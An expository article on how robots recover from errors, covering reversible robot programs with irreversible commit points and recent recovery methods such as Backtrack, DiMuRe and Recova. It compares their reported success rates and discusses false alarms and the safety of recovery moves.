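Most commercial robot controllers let a programmer step backwards through a program like this, mainly to find bugs. But they only reverse the order of the commands and run each one unchanged, as Laursen, Buch and colleagues point out in *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks* (2014). The arm is already above the hole and the gripper is already open, so commands 4 and 3 do nothing. The arm then moves down to the hole and comes back up empty.

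To take the peg out, the robot also has to replace each command with its inverse. Rising becomes lowering and releasing becomes grasping, so the arm goes down, grips the peg and lifts it out. A saga's compensating steps run in reverse order too.

Finding the inverse can be difficult. A move command may give only the destination, so the robot can return to its starting point only if it recorded where that was. Some inverses also depend on context. If a program switches on the gripper's power and then releases a part, the reversed program would grasp the part and then switch off the power, which might let the part fall.

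Laursen, Ellekilde and Schultz (2018), in *Modelling reversible execution of robotic assembly*, built a programming language that derives the inverse of each command automatically but lets the programmer override it. Lanese, Schultz and Ulidowski (2021), in *Reversible Execution for Robustness in Embodied AI and Industrial Robots*, describe its three classes of operation:

- Directly reversible operations need only the same motion in reverse, as when an arm returns along its path.
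- Indirectly reversible operations need different instructions, which the programmer has to write. A robot can push a box away with a closed gripper, but has to grip the box to pull it back.
- Non-reversible operations have no inverse. Cutting and welding are examples, and so is gluing, because pulling the parts aside does not give back two clean surfaces. *A Software Structure for Control and Monitoring of Flexible Automation*, a thesis on reversible robot programs, adds painting, which a robot can repeat but never undo.

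In 13 industrial cases, about 76% of the operations were reversible, though many needed a different physical action to reverse them. A long program is therefore likely to contain at least one irreversible operation. The robot can back up only as far as the most recent irreversible operation, which therefore acts as a commit point.

### Two hundred assemblies

To test the language, Laursen and colleagues had a robot assemble 100 each of two industrial products without a pause. There were 22 errors, and the robot corrected 18 of them by backing up and trying again. A second attempt may work because the arm grips and positions a part slightly differently each time, whereas in a perfectly predictable system it would usually fail in the same way as the first.

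The robot corrected errors such as pegs that missed their holes, screws the gripper failed to pick up, and misaligned screws. When it dropped a tube, it reversed its steps until it reached the feeder and took a new one. Retrying did not help when the gripper's air hose caught on the platform and pulled the gripper out of line. In another case, a crooked screw had pushed a bracket out of place, which the system could not detect.

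Recovery reduced the rate of errors that needed a person from about one in nine assemblies to one in fifty. Because the trial had only 22 errors, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 95%. The trial did not compare the method with repeating the failed command, so it is unclear how many of the 18 corrections depended on going back further.

### Retracing the arm's path

Many newer robots have no list of commands to invert. They use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, present a recovery method for these models that does not require retraining them:

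1. While the robot works, a small added network reads the model's internal signals and estimates the probability that the attempt will fail. The researchers trained it on recordings labelled only as successes or failures.
2. If the probability passes a threshold, such as 0.97, the arm stops following the model and retraces its recent path. It reverses the movements it actually made, because a table may have blocked some of those the model requested.
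3. The model takes over again from the earlier position.

Landeg and Tambe tested Backtrack with three models on simulated tasks with several steps:

| Model | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

Both versions had twice the usual time limit. On its own, doubling the limit raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, so extra time does not explain the gains. Backtrack helped less on shorter tasks, where the models already did well. Success fell slightly in three of nine combinations of model and task set.

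All the tests were in simulation. Backtrack does not restore objects or their surroundings. If the model knocks over a cup, the cup stays on its side, and the returning arm may push it further. In a separate test, Backtrack raised success by 2.8 points when the arm had to travel back, compared with 5.7 when the simulator put it back instantly. The instant return was more precise and took no time, but the test does not show which difference mattered more.

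### The arm, the scene and the glass

For a robot, "rollback" can mean returning the arm to an earlier position, restoring the scene around it, or restoring the value that someone lost. Suppose a household robot takes an heirloom wine glass from a cupboard, then drops and breaks it. The arm can retrace its path to the cupboard almost exactly, and the robot's log might record a successful rollback. But the robot can't restore the scene, because it can't turn the pieces back into the glass. Sweeping the floor only makes it safe to walk on. A new glass would make up for the loss of an ordinary one, but not for the loss of an heirloom.

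The three can also come apart in other ways:

| What went wrong | Can the arm return? | Can the robot restore the scene? | Can anyone restore the value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game tile fell over | Yes | Yes, by standing it up | Nothing of value was lost |
| An assembly robot dropped a tube | Yes | Not by fetching a new tube, which leaves the old one where it fell | Yes, with the new tube |
| Milk stood on the counter overnight | Yes | Yes, by putting it back in the fridge | Yes, by buying more |
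| The grandmother's glass broke | Yes | No | No |

The milk is hard to check automatically because a camera would show the carton back in its usual place even if the milk had gone off.

### Retry, repair or reset

Some systems choose how far to go back according to what went wrong. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to supervise the model that moves the arm. It watches whether the arm moves smoothly and whether its path resembles earlier successes. Every few steps it lets the model continue or chooses one of three remedies:

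- Retry returns the arm to the best position in its last 15 steps, which suits a slightly misplaced grip.
- Repair looks back 30 steps for a position in which the arm was not touching anything. This suits an arm that is pressing against an obstacle.
- Reset ends the attempt and starts the task again from the beginning.

During training, the network gained 1 point for completing the task and lost 0.1 for a retry, 0.3 for a repair and 0.5 for a reset. These penalties discourage unnecessary recovery, but they do not depend on what the robot might break. A reset is also much easier in a simulator, which can put every object back at once, than in a kitchen, where somebody has to do it. Zhang and colleagues sensibly counted every attempt with a reset as a failure.

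Yi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DiMuRe*, describe a system for robots that run written programs. It has three levels of recovery:

- It can reuse part of the original program. If someone has moved a bowl 8 cm to the left, the robot repeats its recorded grasping motion 8 cm further left.
- It can use a ready-made recovery skill, such as measuring an object that has tipped over and choosing a new way to grip it.
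- After the original program has ended, a language model that can read images can write new code for whatever remains to be done.

Before the robot tries a new grasp, DiMuRe checks that it has the measurements and the time it needs. Afterwards it checks that the object moves with the gripper. If it doesn't, DiMuRe tries the next method, up to three attempts for the whole task.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on real robots, that focuses on restoring the scene. One model performs the task and another performs recovery skills, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on its peg or standing a fallen mahjong tile upright. A coding agent first develops these skills in a simulated copy of the workstation, because exploring failures on real robots risks damaging objects and requires repeated manual resets. The researchers then train the recovery model further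 on real attempts and human demonstrations.

When a monitoring model detects that the scene needs correction, the robot tries the matching skill for up to 50 seconds. The monitor then compares the scene with pictures from the start of the task. Objects need not be in their exact original places, as long as the robot can try the task again. If the attempt fails, a person takes over, and the robot can learn from what the person does.

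| System | Test | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry, repair and reset, with the model π0.5 | Simulated long tasks with a random disturbance | 40.2% | 87.2% |
| DiMuRe, first two levels | 801 simulated cases with scheduled disturbances | 58.7% | 77.7% |
| DiMuRe, all three levels | The same cases, with extra time | 58.7% | 81.9% |
| Recova | 80 trials on real robots | 77.5% | 87.5% |

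The largest gain comes from the test that best suits the method. Zhang and colleagues disturbed the robot by replacing five commands in a row with random ones. This pushes the arm off its path, an error that moving the arm back directly corrects. Without the disturbance, the same model improved only from 92.4% to 95.2%. DiMuRe was tested on a wider range of problems, including moved objects and slipping grips. Its third level added about four points, but it also had up to 400 extra steps and could interrupt the original program early, so the new code may not account for all of the gain.

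Recova's result is the most relevant to real workplaces but the least certain. With the recovery skills, there were eight more successes in 80 trials, and some of that difference could be chance. Further training on the task itself helped much more, raising success from 23.8% to 77.5% before the researchers switched on the recovery skills. While the researchers collected training data for one task, people had to take over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and none of seven in the fourth.

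### When recovery makes things worse

A recovery system can interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded. If it rescues a share c of the failures but spoils a share b of the successes, then according to Landeg and Tambe the success rate changes by

c·F − b·S

where F and S are the original shares of failures and successes. On one set of simulated tasks, π0.5 already succeeded 99.2% of the time. Rescuing every failure would add 0.8 points, but spoiling just 1% of the successes would take away almost a full point.

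False alarms are a bigger problem for a good robot than for a poor one. In recordings of 2,772 attempts by π0.5, of which 135 failed, Backtrack's usual threshold caught 80% of the failures and flagged 2% of the successes, or about 108 correct alarms and 53 false ones. A lower threshold of 0.90 caught 96% of the failures, but more than half of its alarms were false. When Landeg and Tambe combined that threshold with long retreats, success on the long tasks fell from 94.7% to 92.8%.

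DiMuRe also made results worse in some cases. When the place where an object belonged moved by 12 cm, the first two levels raised the number of successes from 49 to 77 out of 90, but when it moved by only 6 cm, they lowered the number from 79 to 67. The original program could already cope with most of the small shifts, so the first two levels had few failures to repair and many successful runs to disrupt. Yi and colleagues left the 6 cm cases out of their main results but report them in an appendix. With those cases included, the first two levels still raised overall success from 61.6% to 77.3%.

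In these figures, every failure counts the same, whether the robot leaves a cup on the table or breaks it. The published results for Backtrack, DiMuRe, Recova and Zhang and colleagues' system don't include how many objects the robots damaged while trying to recover. A designer needs that number to decide how often a robot should retry.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in five assembly errors are random and a retry fixes 90% of them. The rest have a lasting cause, such as a snagged hose, and retrying never helps. Each failed retry makes a lasting cause more likely. If a successful retry saves $5 of a worker's time and every retry has a 1% chance of ruining the part, the robot should call the worker sooner for a more valuable part:

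| Failed retries so far | Chance that the next retry works | Value of the part above which the robot should stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | $360 |
| 1 | 26% | about $130 |
| 2 | 3% | about $17 |

A fixed limit of three attempts would be too many for most parts in this example.

### Checking the recovery moves

A recovery move is a new physical action, and it can hurt someone or break something just as the original action could. For example, the system of Zhang and colleagues keeps the gripper open during a retry or repair. This would free a trapped finger, but it would drop a glass held a metre above the floor. Backtrack replays the gripper's commands in reverse, so the gripper stays closed until the arm returns to the point where it closed. This protects the glass but would drag the finger along. Before the arm moves, a gate therefore has to check what the gripper is holding and whether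 anything supports it, as it would before an ordinary release.

The path back also needs checking, because a person may have reached in to catch the falling glass in the few seconds since the arm passed through safely. The safety filter therefore has to stay on during the retreat and be able to stop the arm partway.

Recova's monitor is far too slow to protect someone whose hand is trapped, though the delay may be acceptable for a problem like a crooked ring. It checks for problems every ten seconds and typically takes another 4.5 seconds to return a result, while the robot keeps working. If something goes wrong just after a check, the robot could continue for more than 14 seconds before it reacts.

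DiMuRe's checks before each attempt are a useful start, but they mainly test whether a method can run, not whether it could hurt someone. The check after each attempt tests the grasp and would not detect that the arm had knocked over a jug on the way.

A retry can also repeat an effect that the robot cannot undo. Suppose a robot applies glue to a panel, fails to place the cover, and backs up to the start of the task. Running the whole program again would add a second layer of glue, much as an agent restored from a checkpoint may send a second payment. In 2014 Laursen and colleagues proposed letting programmers mark points beyond which a robot must not reverse. With such a mark after the gluing step, the robot would retry only the placement of the cover. It would also need a time limit, because the glue may set before the cover is in place.
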